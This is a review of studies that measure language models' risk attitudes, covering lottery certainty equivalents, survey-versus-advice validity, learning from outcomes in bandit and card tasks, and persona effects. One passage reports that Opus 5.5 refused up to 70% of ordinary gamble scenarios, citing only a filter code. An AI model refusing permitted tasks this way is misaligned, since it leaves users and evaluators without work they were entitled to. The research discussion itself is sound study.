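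Results from Fish and colleagues raise further doubt about the trend towards risk neutrality. They asked models for advice on five lotteries with large prizes: a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion. On average, certainty equivalents were 40% below the expected value for GPT-4.1, 37% below for GPT-5.1 and 39% below for GPT-5.6 Sol. Risk aversion hardly changed across these generations, although the same models went from clear risk aversion to neutrality in the 20-token gamble.

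A model would get scores like these, averaging roughly 38% below, if it maximised expected value in the three $1,000 lotteries but always recommended the sure money over the two long shots. The averages alone can't confirm that this happened, but it would be sensible advice. For a user with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, a 1% chance of $10 million is worth only about $4,700, although its expected value is $100,000.

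The evidence therefore supports the trend well for modest gambles at even odds, but it does not show that newer models are indifferent to risk when a prize is life-changing or the odds are long.

### Whose tokens, and what they buy

The next part of the battery by Mikaelson and colleagues kept the 20-token gamble but changed who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models were more cautious when the recipient was a human than when it was the model itself, and none were less cautious.

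| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Llama's scores all lie between 9.5 and 10.5, so it may be risk-neutral in every case and break the tie at 10 tokens differently. The shifts in Kimi, Opus and GLM are too large to come from tie-breaking. They could still reflect the models' beliefs about the recipient instead of their own attitudes to risk, because the prompt told them to estimate what the recipient would want. A model that expects people to dislike risk will choose the sure amount more often for a person, whatever its own attitude. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no clear distinction between recipients.

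The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more processors for future tasks or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. The researchers didn't actually provide any of these, so this tests how models respond to a described consequence.

Of 42 valid comparisons with the version in which tokens had no use, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Most were small. Only two of the 18 exceeded one token, both from Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences. Gemini didn't respond to processors or steering, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when a person would receive money.

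### Realistic settings and the Claude exceptions

The most realistic part of the battery has 13 short scenarios. Six concern human affairs such as medicine, farming and public transport, and seven concern an AI's own resources or standing. Mikaelson and colleagues first measured how each model handled gambles of various sizes and spreads with no story, then checked whether adding the story changed its choices.

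Context rarely affected most of the leading models. It affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in only one case, an investment scenario, and did not affect Sonnet 5 at all. Their predecessors were much more responsive. Across the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the token game, context affected Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 cases, Sonnet 4 in 11 and GPT-4o in 10.

The investment scenario puts the model in charge of a teachers' pension fund. It can choose a fund that returns a fixed percentage each year, or one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. In a reply the researchers reproduce, Opus 5 turned down the risky fund when the fixed return was about 6%. It acknowledged that the risky fund averaged 7%, but argued that a pension fund should maximise its chance of meeting its obligations.

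This is a different goal, and it doesn't require risk aversion. If the fund needs 5% a year to pay its pensions, the fixed return always meets the target and the risky fund meets it half the time. Someone who cares only about the target will choose the fixed return, but would choose the risky fund if the target were 8%. So a model that looks cautious in this scenario might gamble with an underfunded pension.

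Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. It was more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios than when given only the numbers, especially in those about its own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. It often worked out the expected value and then gave reasons to set it aside, so its caution depends on whether a scenario suggests such reasons. This makes its behaviour harder to predict from its choices in a lottery, but may make it better suited to situations where the numbers don't cover everything relevant.

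Opus 5.5 is a different kind of exception because it often refused to choose. It refused 70% of the time in the scenarios about AI and 33% in those about human affairs. When playing for its own tokens, it refused every time in some versions, even though the tokens had no use. It also refused up to a third of the time in some of the bare gambles. The refusals came with a safety filter code but no reason, so they may reflect the filter more than any attitude to risk.

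Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are moving towards one of two extremes, excessive refusal or persistent risk neutrality. Only one model refuses excessively, so it is too early to call that a trend. But Opus 5 shows that a highly capable model need not be risk-neutral.

### Surveys, lotteries and advice

A test made up only of gambles can't show whether its scores predict anything else. Fish and colleagues tested this by comparing 29 models' survey and lottery scores with the advice those models gave on real dilemmas. The other 25 of their 54 models had failed the initial checks.

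They scored advice in two ways. In the writing test, a judge model compared the models' responses, and these comparisons produced a ranking, much as game results produce chess ratings. In the rating test, each model chose between a response by Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one by GPT 5.6 Terra, which tends to be careful.

The study also included 547 people, who answered the same 30-question survey and chose between small lotteries with a chance of real payment. Of these, 254 wrote dilemmas from their own lives and rated the two models' responses. The other 293 wrote responses to those dilemmas.

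Survey scores predicted models' results on both tests. In the rating test, a model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey preferred the bolder advice by an extra 0.53 points, on a scale from −2 to 2. Survey scores explained 28% of the variation between models. For people, an extra survey point raised the predicted preference for bolder advice by only 0.17 points, and survey scores explained about 2% of the variation. Survey scores didn't predict how risky people's written advice was.

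Lottery scores did not predict results on either test, for models or people. Scores on the small lotteries could hardly have predicted differences between the models, because 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. The large lotteries separated the models better but still did not predict their advice.

Survey scores were only modestly related to written advice. In a regression, each extra survey point was associated with a 5.1 percentage point increase (standard error 2.3) in the chance that a model would recommend the riskier option. The models' scores ranged only from 2.06 to 3.34, so the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is less than 7 percentage points. The published scores imply a correlation of about 0.40 between survey score and the riskiness of written advice.

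Models from the same company also tend to score alike, so the 29 models are not independent cases. Among the ten OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.1. The survey may therefore be more useful for distinguishing companies' styles than for choosing between two models from the same company.

Fish and colleagues ran several checks:

- Two other judge models produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.96.
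- Controlling for writing style made little difference. When other models rewrote the responses in their own voices, the new rating scores correlated at 0.92 or more with the originals.
- The survey remained predictive under three versions of the prompt. The relationship grew stronger as models did more reasoning, but for written advice it disappeared at the lowest reasoning setting.
- Of seven newer models, two failed the reliability checks and the other five roughly fitted the earlier trend.

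Two other checks are less reassuring. The judge model agreed with people about which response was riskier, or whether the two were equal, in 66% of cases, compared with 39% expected by chance. The researchers also tested whether models told users what they wanted to hear. Each extra point on the user's own survey score raised the chance of risky advice by 3.2 percentage points. This effect was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 2.4 points, so the user's attitude could matter as much as the model's.

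The two batteries rank Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order, so a single score can mislead. In the lottery tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Opus 5 was the most cautious leading model and GPT-5.6 Sol was close to risk-neutral. On the dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the safest advice of all 29 models, while Opus 5's was riskier than average. Excluding ties, the judge would be expected to rate Opus 5's response riskier in about 73% of comparisons between the two. A company that used lottery scores to choose between them would therefore get the less careful adviser.

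Most of Anthropic's models gave bold survey answers but were cautious about money. Opus 5 gave whitewater rafting at high water a 5 out of 7, but recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey may measure openness to new experiences in these models, while the lotteries measure caution about money.

### Drones, triage and investments

A third study, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement between settings. It tested six models and 100 people on three tasks without stated odds: flying a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between three assets with different volatility.

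In each task, the model or person also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The rating was meant to separate belief from attitude, because a model that takes a dangerous route may not have realised it was dangerous. The researchers sorted decisions into five levels of boldness and fitted a curve relating boldness to reported danger. They used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude, so a higher score means bolder decisions at the same reported danger.

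Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. Of these five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the least cautious of all six in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33.

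Leaving out the one model that doesn't fit will always improve the result, but that alone does not explain the result here. If the models' order on each task were random, the chance that some group of five would keep the same order across all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400.

It is less clear what stayed the same across tasks. Suppose two models fly the same way, but one rates a given wind at 40 and the other rates it at 60. At any given rating, the second model will look bolder, although it took no more risk. If models have steady habits in how they use a 100-point scale, those habits alone could preserve the order across tasks. The drone task has an extra problem, because the model rated the danger after the flight, with its collisions listed, so a reckless pilot would have seen more evidence of danger.

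To rule this out, researchers could give every model the same conditions and compare the models' decisions directly. They could also state the danger in the prompt instead of asking the models to name it.

The finding also concerns which models are usually more careful than others, not how careful each one is. Sun and colleagues report that the same model's curves differed somewhat between tasks, and that how sharply a model responded to rising danger in one task did not carry over to another. The ranking helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether the more careful one is careful enough for a given job.

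### When a repeatable score does not predict conduct

A test is repeatable if it gives the same result when rerun, and it has predictive validity if that result predicts something outside the test. A very noisy score can't predict much, but repeatability doesn't guarantee predictive validity. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent in the 20-token gamble hardly varied, yet it didn't predict the model's careful advice.

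In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute separated the two properties in another domain. They measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities to which a user might donate, using both paired choices and direct rankings. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

The preferences predicted the models' advice better than their refusals. They correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with advice on which of two entities a user should support, and at 0.57 to 0.83 with refusals, since models more often declined to advise on less-preferred entities.

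The researchers then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

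In longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect. Slama and colleagues warn that these tests, with only ten entities and five attempts per task, were too small to detect a slight one. They suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences during a task. Such training could also outweigh caution, although this study didn't measure risk attitudes. An agent that prefers safe options in a questionnaire may still take risky shortcuts if its training rewards finishing the task.

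Other work has found similar gaps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict models' choices in games from their answers to direct questions. The attempt covers only the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, but the predictions still differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between preferences and behaviour, even though rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of their further choices of the same kind.

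The way a test asks for an answer can contribute to such gaps. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that many evaluations force models to choose between two options, which mixes genuine preferences with other influences. A price list also forces this choice, even on a model with no view about tokens. Calculating the expected value is an easy way to choose, so the model may do it throughout the test but have no reason to do it when a user asks about changing careers.

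Fish and colleagues compared models with one another and found that those with higher survey scores tend to give bolder advice. This doesn't show how any one model's caution changes between a chat, an investment decision and a coding task. An evaluator who wants to approve one model for one job needs to know that, and can find out only by testing the model in conditions close to the job.

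## Experiments in which models learn the odds from outcomes

A model that learns the odds from outcomes and starts to gamble more may have become more willing to take risks, or it may only have raised its estimate of the gamble's value. None of the main experiments tested for the difference by giving models an unrelated gamble before and after learning, so any conclusion about risk attitudes has to come from the pattern of choices.

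The experiments also differ in how the model learns the odds. In one it reads a finished list of payoffs, and in others it chooses repeatedly, with full or partial feedback.

### Lists of past payoffs

In the least demanding of these experiments, by Ge and colleagues, 20 models read the past payoffs of two options and chose once. Seven were commercial models, seven were open-weight models and six were intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so they are not 20 independent cases. All of them faced the same three pairs of gambles.

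| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 payoffs for each option, drawn at random using those odds. The researchers used four different draws for each list length, both orders of the options and three kinds of requested explanation. That made 324 questions per model, and each model answered each one ten times. The researchers also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

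The benchmark was a risk-neutral agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value. Across all the questions, the choice rates of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the benchmark's at 0.86 or more. The correlations for four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5. Correlations between models in the same group were above 0.8, while those between models in different groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

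Neither group behaved much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices correlated with the benchmark at only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Swapping the order of the two options made almost no difference to the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. The reasoning models also changed less when the prompt asked for an explanation. Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most models towards the benchmark, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Ge and colleagues suggest that a conversational model without training in mathematics may just become wordier when asked for mathematics.

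### Gains, losses and consistency

The reasoning models also looked nearly insensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses. Switching from winning $5,000 to losing $5,000 changes the outcome itself, though Ge and colleagues call it a change of frame. In the disease problem, by contrast, the two versions describe the same outcome in different words.

The frame-consistency score is highest when an agent switches options between the gain and loss versions. A risk-neutral agent switches because it prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $3,500, but prefers a sure loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss also gets a perfect score on this pair. But an agent risk-averse enough to take the sure amount both times gets the lowest possible score, even though its attitude to risk never changed.

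This may explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers. It also limits what the result shows about the reasoning models. They apply the same calculation to gains and losses, but the experiment didn't test whether rewording the same outcome would change their choices.

### Two models and their fitted parameters

Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to each model's choices, with separate values of the consistency parameter β for gains and losses. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 show the contrast between the two groups. The last column gives the correlation between the fitted theory's predictions and the model's choices.

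| Model and condition | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, stated odds | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1, lists | 1.01 | 0.99 | 460 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1, stated odds | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1, lists | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 39 | 0.58 |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that GPT-5.1 was slightly risk-averse over gains when it read the odds (σ = 0.87) and risk-neutral when it read the lists (σ = 1.01). But the stated odds offer only three pairs of gambles, and many parameter values lead to the same choices. With σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, the formulas favour option A in the first two pairs and option B in the third. They do the same with σ = γ = 1, and with σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, the values that the researchers got for GPT-5.1 from a standard version of prospect theory. The choices therefore cannot show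 whether GPT-5.1 dislikes spread in its gains, as σ = 0.87 implies, or likes it, as σ = 1.33 implies.

The published margins of error are also a reason to treat the estimates with caution. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ with stated odds runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. The estimates for people are just as unstable, with σ at 0.87 in one version of the theory and 0.04 in the other. Ge and colleagues say the parameters can be hard to identify and can hit the limits set for the fit, and they advise readers to rely on broad comparisons between models.

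GPT-4.1's parameters are even harder to interpret as an attitude. With β at 0.01, its choices looked random for losses when it read the odds and for gains when it read the lists. But they may not have been random, because the theory has no term for the order of the options. A model that always picked the first option would look random once the researchers had averaged over both orders.

The σ of 1.53 in the last row suggests that GPT-4.1 was, if anything, wary of large losses when it read the lists, rather than fond of risk. The choices about gains carried almost no weight in that fit, so the estimate must come from the losses, where a σ above 1 makes a large loss disproportionately bad. This reading is uncertain because the fit is poor.

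### The description-history gap

Every frontier model's choices moved away from the risk-neutral benchmark when lists of outcomes replaced stated odds. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People's choices moved closer to the benchmark.

Part of the human gap comes from unrepresentative samples, and the lists could have created the same problem. With 20 independent draws from each option in the first pair, option A, which has the higher expected value, has the better record only about 54% of the time. If the benchmark had used the true odds, even a model that calculated perfectly from the lists would often have seemed to choose wrongly. GPT-5.1 would then have been very unlikely to stay so close to the benchmark, so the benchmark probably used the frequencies in each list. In that case, the conversational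 models' gap comes from how they used the evidence.

Results from the open reasoning models suggest that arithmetic is part of the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, the fitted theory predicted choices almost perfectly when the model read the odds, with a correlation of 1.00, but the correlation fell to 0.54 with lists. For the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. Multiplying a stated probability by a payoff takes one step, while a list requires the model to count the payoffs first, and small models seem to make mistakes in the counting.

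Ge and colleagues attribute the split between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They found no systematic effect of the later training stages in the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so they suggest that the difference arises in the first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. This is consistent with the choices the models made from stated odds. With lists of outcomes, however, the fit for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version rose from 0.61 after the first stage to 0.96 after the second. Learning to use such lists may therefore take more training than learning to use stated odds, at least in a small model.

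None of this is good evidence that the models' attitude to risk changed. The researchers measured the gap by how closely choices followed expected value, and a model can depart from expected value by being too bold, too cautious or erratic. Only the second pair includes a sure amount. The frontier reasoning models seem to have formed accurate beliefs from the lists and then applied the same rule as before. The conversational models' choices changed more, but misreading and sensitivity to order could explain the changes.

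### Reading is easier than finding out

A model that reads a list of outcomes sees the whole record at once, without having to choose what to look at or risk anything to learn more. A small description-history gap is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had to collect the outcomes itself.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured the two skills separately. Their game has four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. Presses earn nothing, so a player's only reason to choose one button over another is to learn more. A player using the best possible strategy would name the right button in 67.8% of games. People and the best language models both did so in about 61%.

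The researchers then worked out how much success each player lost by choosing buttons poorly and how much by drawing wrong conclusions from what it saw. Extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points in the eight models tested with and without it, but cut the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons.

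Without extended reasoning, GPT-5, for example, chose buttons almost regardless of earlier outcomes. After 15 rounds, the button it finally named had an average 52% chance of being the right one, given the evidence it had. With extended reasoning, the average chance was 80%.

Risk attitude doesn't affect play in this game, because presses have no payoffs. When presses do have payoffs, however, poor evidence-gathering can look like a risk attitude. An agent will seem cautious if it fails to go back to a risky option, and bold if it fails to look for a safer one.

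### One hundred rounds with full feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky had each model choose between two options 100 times without telling it the odds. Each choice revealed both the model's own payoff and what the other option would have yielded, so gambling provided no extra information.

The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. In the "chat" version, earlier rounds were part of the conversation. In the "record" version, each new prompt also restated every past choice and payoff. For each task, 40 agents played in each version with each model, and 110 people each played one task. The table shows how often they chose option B.

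| Task | Option A | Option B | Gemini, record | Gemini, chat | GPT, record | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 0 | 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| 2 | Always 0 | 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| 3 | 6 or 0, even odds | 8 or 0, paying whenever A pays | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 or 0, even odds | 9 or 0, paying whenever A doesn't | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

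In Task 1, the gamble pays 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points per round on average. Choosing it in all 100 rounds would lose 10 points on average, while always choosing option A would lose nothing. A risk-neutral or risk-averse agent that knew the odds would never take the gamble. The models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds, and people took it in 71%.

The models took the losing gamble in Task 1 but mostly refused the winning one in Task 2. Both choices follow the usual outcome and neglect the rare one, as people tend to do in decisions from experience. A taste for risk could explain the first choice, but no single attitude to spread can explain both. The Task 2 gamble is the mirror image of the Task 1 gamble, with exactly the same spread and an average return of 0.1, so an agent that likes spread should take it eagerly.

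#### Following the last outcome

To see how the models chose, Horowitz and Plonsky compared the models' choices with simple rules. One rule, picking whichever option paid more in the previous round, predicted 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average across the four tasks, but only 67% of people's. Another rule, picking the option with the higher average payoff so far, predicted 51% to 67% of the models' choices, even though the models could have worked out the averages from the record.

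An agent that follows the last outcome takes the Task 1 gamble after every +1 and avoids it after every −10, so it gambles in about 90% of rounds. GPT-4o mini did this when it had the full record, and the rule matched 98% of its choices. In Task 4, each option does better half of the time, so the same rule picks the better option in half of the rounds. In the chat version, both models also picked the better option in half of the rounds, and the rule matched all of their choices.

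GPT-4o mini's 49% in Task 2 probably reflects a different habit from the other models', although it looks more sensible than their results. In the chat version, 92% of its choices matched a rule of staying with an option after a positive payoff and otherwise switching. An agent following this rule always leaves option A, which pays 0, for option B. It then usually switches back, because B usually pays −1. It therefore chooses B, the winning gamble, about 53% of the time without having learned that B is worth choosing.

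A learner that weighed every outcome equally would do better in Task 1, but not perfectly. After 100 rounds, the gamble's total would still be positive for about 45% of such learners. Limited evidence alone can therefore explain a lot of gambling, but not a rate of 90%.

People reached similar totals in a different way. After a −10 that they had avoided by playing safe, they switched to the gamble 58% of the time, compared with 48% after a +1. Surprise seems to have made them switch, even towards the option that had just done badly. No model did this. The models' choices changed sharply in the round after a rare event, but the effect had almost disappeared one round later.

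This is a difference in beliefs, or at least in which evidence guides the models' choices. It is not evidence that they came to like or dislike risk more as they played. In most cases, how often they chose the better option hardly changed over the 100 rounds.

#### Do newer models do the same?

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with current models. Other evidence suggests that a strong reasoning model with the full record would not show the same extreme reliance on the last outcome. GPT-5.1's choices from Ge and colleagues' lists followed the frequencies closely, and the record version of the 100-round game gives a model similar information. Such a model might still take the Task 1 gamble in a large minority of runs, because the record would often favour the gamble.

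Under partial feedback, some later models have the opposite problem and switch options too rarely. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two options, X and Y, for 100 rounds. In one version, both options produced a reward equally often, about a quarter of the time. The models almost always began with X, and an early win made them more likely to stay with it.

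With its least random settings, Gemini 2.5 chose X in 61% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 44 points between runs. That is close to the maximum possible, so most runs must have stuck almost entirely to one option. People chose X 49% of the time, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The two options were equally good and equally risky, so the models' persistence is not evidence about their attitude to risk. If one option had been a gamble, though, the same habit could have looked like strong caution in some runs and recklessness in others.

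Training can also create such habits. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning to imitate a good exploration strategy. The models often earned more than the strategy they were copying, but some did so with variants of it that could give up on an option too early after a few poor results. This is another example of the hot stove effect, which can go unnoticed when the average score is higher.

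In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, although the two versions were formally equivalent. The paper's explanation is that pre-training leads models to expect good rewards to be positive numbers, so a model that sees only negative ones keeps looking for something better. If so, the extra exploration comes from a mistaken belief about what rewards are available, though an observer could easily take it for boldness in response to losses. The experiment had few repetitions, however, and the paper says more are needed to draw firm statistical conclusions.

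### Decks of cards and coloured boxes

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a task in which players learn the odds with one that states them. The study tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and recruited 120 people for each task.

The learning task was a reworded version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test. Players drew from four decks over 80 rounds and saw the result of each draw. Decks A and B paid high rewards but had penalties large enough to make them bad choices in the long run. Decks C and D paid less but had smaller penalties and a better average. Penalties came less often in B than in A, and less often in D than in C.

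All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to the performance of two standard learning algorithms. In the researchers' fitted model of learning, all five relied more on accumulated past results than people did, rather than only on the last outcome. A language model that does this can avoid a deck with a rare penalty long after the penalty occurred, which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to do in the 100-round game. The tasks differ, but this is some evidence that the earlier result does not hold for language models in general.

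A good score here does not show a player's attitude to risk, because the good decks have both a higher average payoff and smaller penalties. A risk-neutral player and a very cautious one should both end up choosing them.

The choice between decks C and D is more informative, because they have the same long-run average. In the last ten rounds, people drew from the two about equally. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, whose penalties are rare, while the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, preferred C, whose penalties are frequent but smaller. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. Preferring D could reflect a greater tolerance for rare, large losses, or it could reflect limited experience, since a deck with rare penalties looks better than it is until a penalty occurs. Showing the models the true odds of C and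 D after the game and having them choose again would help to distinguish these two explanations.

The researchers used the Cambridge Gambling Task to test decisions with stated odds. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. They guess the colour of that box and stake 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on the guess. People staked around 25% when there were six red boxes and four blue ones, and much more as the odds improved. The models' stakes varied less with the odds. The reasoning models staked around 90% whatever the odds, Claude more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50% and Gemini usually less than 30%.

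Li and colleagues treat the 95% stake as optimal because it maximises expected points. But with six boxes against four, a player who stakes 95% loses nearly everything in four rounds out of ten. Only a risk-neutral player should want to take that bet, so "near-optimal" in the paper's title partly means that some models showed little caution.

Three models seemed to reverse between the two tasks. o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude had higher fitted loss aversion than people when they learned the odds from outcomes, but were more risk-seeking than people when they read the odds. GPT-4o did not differ from people in loss aversion but was more risk-averse with stated odds.

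These results do not show that experience made the first three models cautious, because loss aversion in the card task and risk aversion in the box task are parameters of different theories, fitted to different kinds of choice. In the card task, a player who reacts strongly to penalties also learns sooner which decks are bad, so high fitted loss aversion could describe a good learner who only wants more points. Showing a change of attitude would have required offering the same gamble with the odds stated and with the odds learned from outcomes.

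To check whether GPT-4o's behaviour survived changes to the prompt, the researchers rewrote both gambling tasks in 19 ways and ran each version ten times. The changes included medical and economic settings, arithmetic changes to the scores, and instructions to play a risk-taking or risk-averse person. The general pattern of choices stayed the same. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model from 2024, and ten runs can miss moderate differences. It also fits poorly with the larger effect of negative numbers in *Semantic Bandits*.

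The way an agent stores its experience could matter as much as the wording. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), one kind of agent playing the Iowa task updates a written plan using only its old plan and the last three rounds. If a deck has a 10% chance of a penalty, three draws from it will contain no penalty about 73% of the time. Unless the old plan mentions the penalty, the agent may go back to a deck that has caused it large losses. A developer could make the agent look more cautious by changing its memory, without changing the underlying model.

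### Learning where a predator attacks

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate learning and risk attitude separately. Their agents foraged at one of nine locations on a line, with a predator at the far end. The reward was 1 point at location 1, 4 at location 2, and so on up to 81 at location 9. An agent that was attacked lost 10 points and received no reward. The instructions gave the rewards but not the chance of an attack, which was higher closer to the predator.

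Each agent first played 120 rounds alone, 60 against each of two predators, one more dangerous than the other. It saw only the result at the location it had chosen (partial feedback). Each prompt repeated the full history. All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

Some agents had no instructions about risk, while others had a short persona describing an outlook to adopt. The table covers the second half of the solo rounds.

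| Players | Average location | Points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 11.40 | 32.7% |
| Llama, no persona | 4.26 | 11.62 | 23.8% |
| Llama, "averse" persona | 3.11 | 7.70 | 14.5% |
| Llama, "neutral" persona | 4.45 | 12.09 | 26.6% |
| Llama, "risky" persona | 7.18 | 14.68 | 58.1% |

Without a persona, Llama stayed further back than people did but earned about as much. It also learned to tell the predators apart, going to location 5.01 on average against the safer one and 3.49 against the more dangerous one. That difference reflects beliefs, since the instructions were the same for both predators and Llama could only have learned from the outcomes which one was more dangerous.

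To estimate attitudes, Okada and colleagues fitted a formula with three main parts. The agent holds a belief about the chance of an attack at each location. After every round, it adjusts that belief by an amount that depends on its learning rate, α. It then values a location as

Q(x) = V(x) r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) 10^θ

where V is the believed chance of avoiding an attack, r is the reward and θ sets the attitude to risk. With θ = 1, the agent values a location at its expected points. A lower θ makes large rewards count for less relative to the loss of 10.

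Llama without a persona had an average θ of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for people. Its learning rate was higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.53. Under the formula, the model's caution therefore comes partly from its attitude and partly from how quickly it learned.

This division depends on assumed starting beliefs. The formula assumes that every player starts out expecting no chance of an attack at location 1, a 44% chance at location 5 and an 89% chance at location 9. If Llama started out more pessimistic than that, the formula would count some of that pessimism as risk aversion. Periodically asking the agents to estimate the chance of an attack at each location would have tested the assumption.

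#### A persona that asks for the highest average

The personas show how easily beliefs, goals and attitudes get mixed up. Agents given the "averse" persona were told that "the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff", and to weigh gains and losses evenly. That is close to a definition of risk neutrality, and nothing in the persona mentions avoiding risk. Yet these agents stayed near the start and earned about half as much as the agents told to lean towards bolder options.

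Okada and colleagues chose this averse persona based on its results in a separate test of eight personas, with 50 agents each. It produced a θ of 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the neutral persona and 1.40 for the risky one. α also changed, from 0.94 for the averse persona to 0.45 for the risky one, so the personas affected more than risk attitude, although Okada and colleagues read the θ values as different risk preferences.

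An agent that wants the highest average payoff but earns so little has probably misjudged the odds. If it reacts strongly to an early attack and moves back, it stops learning about the locations further forward, where the risky agents were earning more. The fitted θ then describes how the agent behaved but is poor evidence of what it was trying to do.

Two personas produced caution that did not change with experience. One told the agent to take the safe, sure option rather than gamble. The other was milder, telling the agent that it generally saw risk-taking as unwise and leaned towards the safer option. All 100 agents with these personas stayed at location 1, where they could earn at most 1 point a round, for all 120 rounds.

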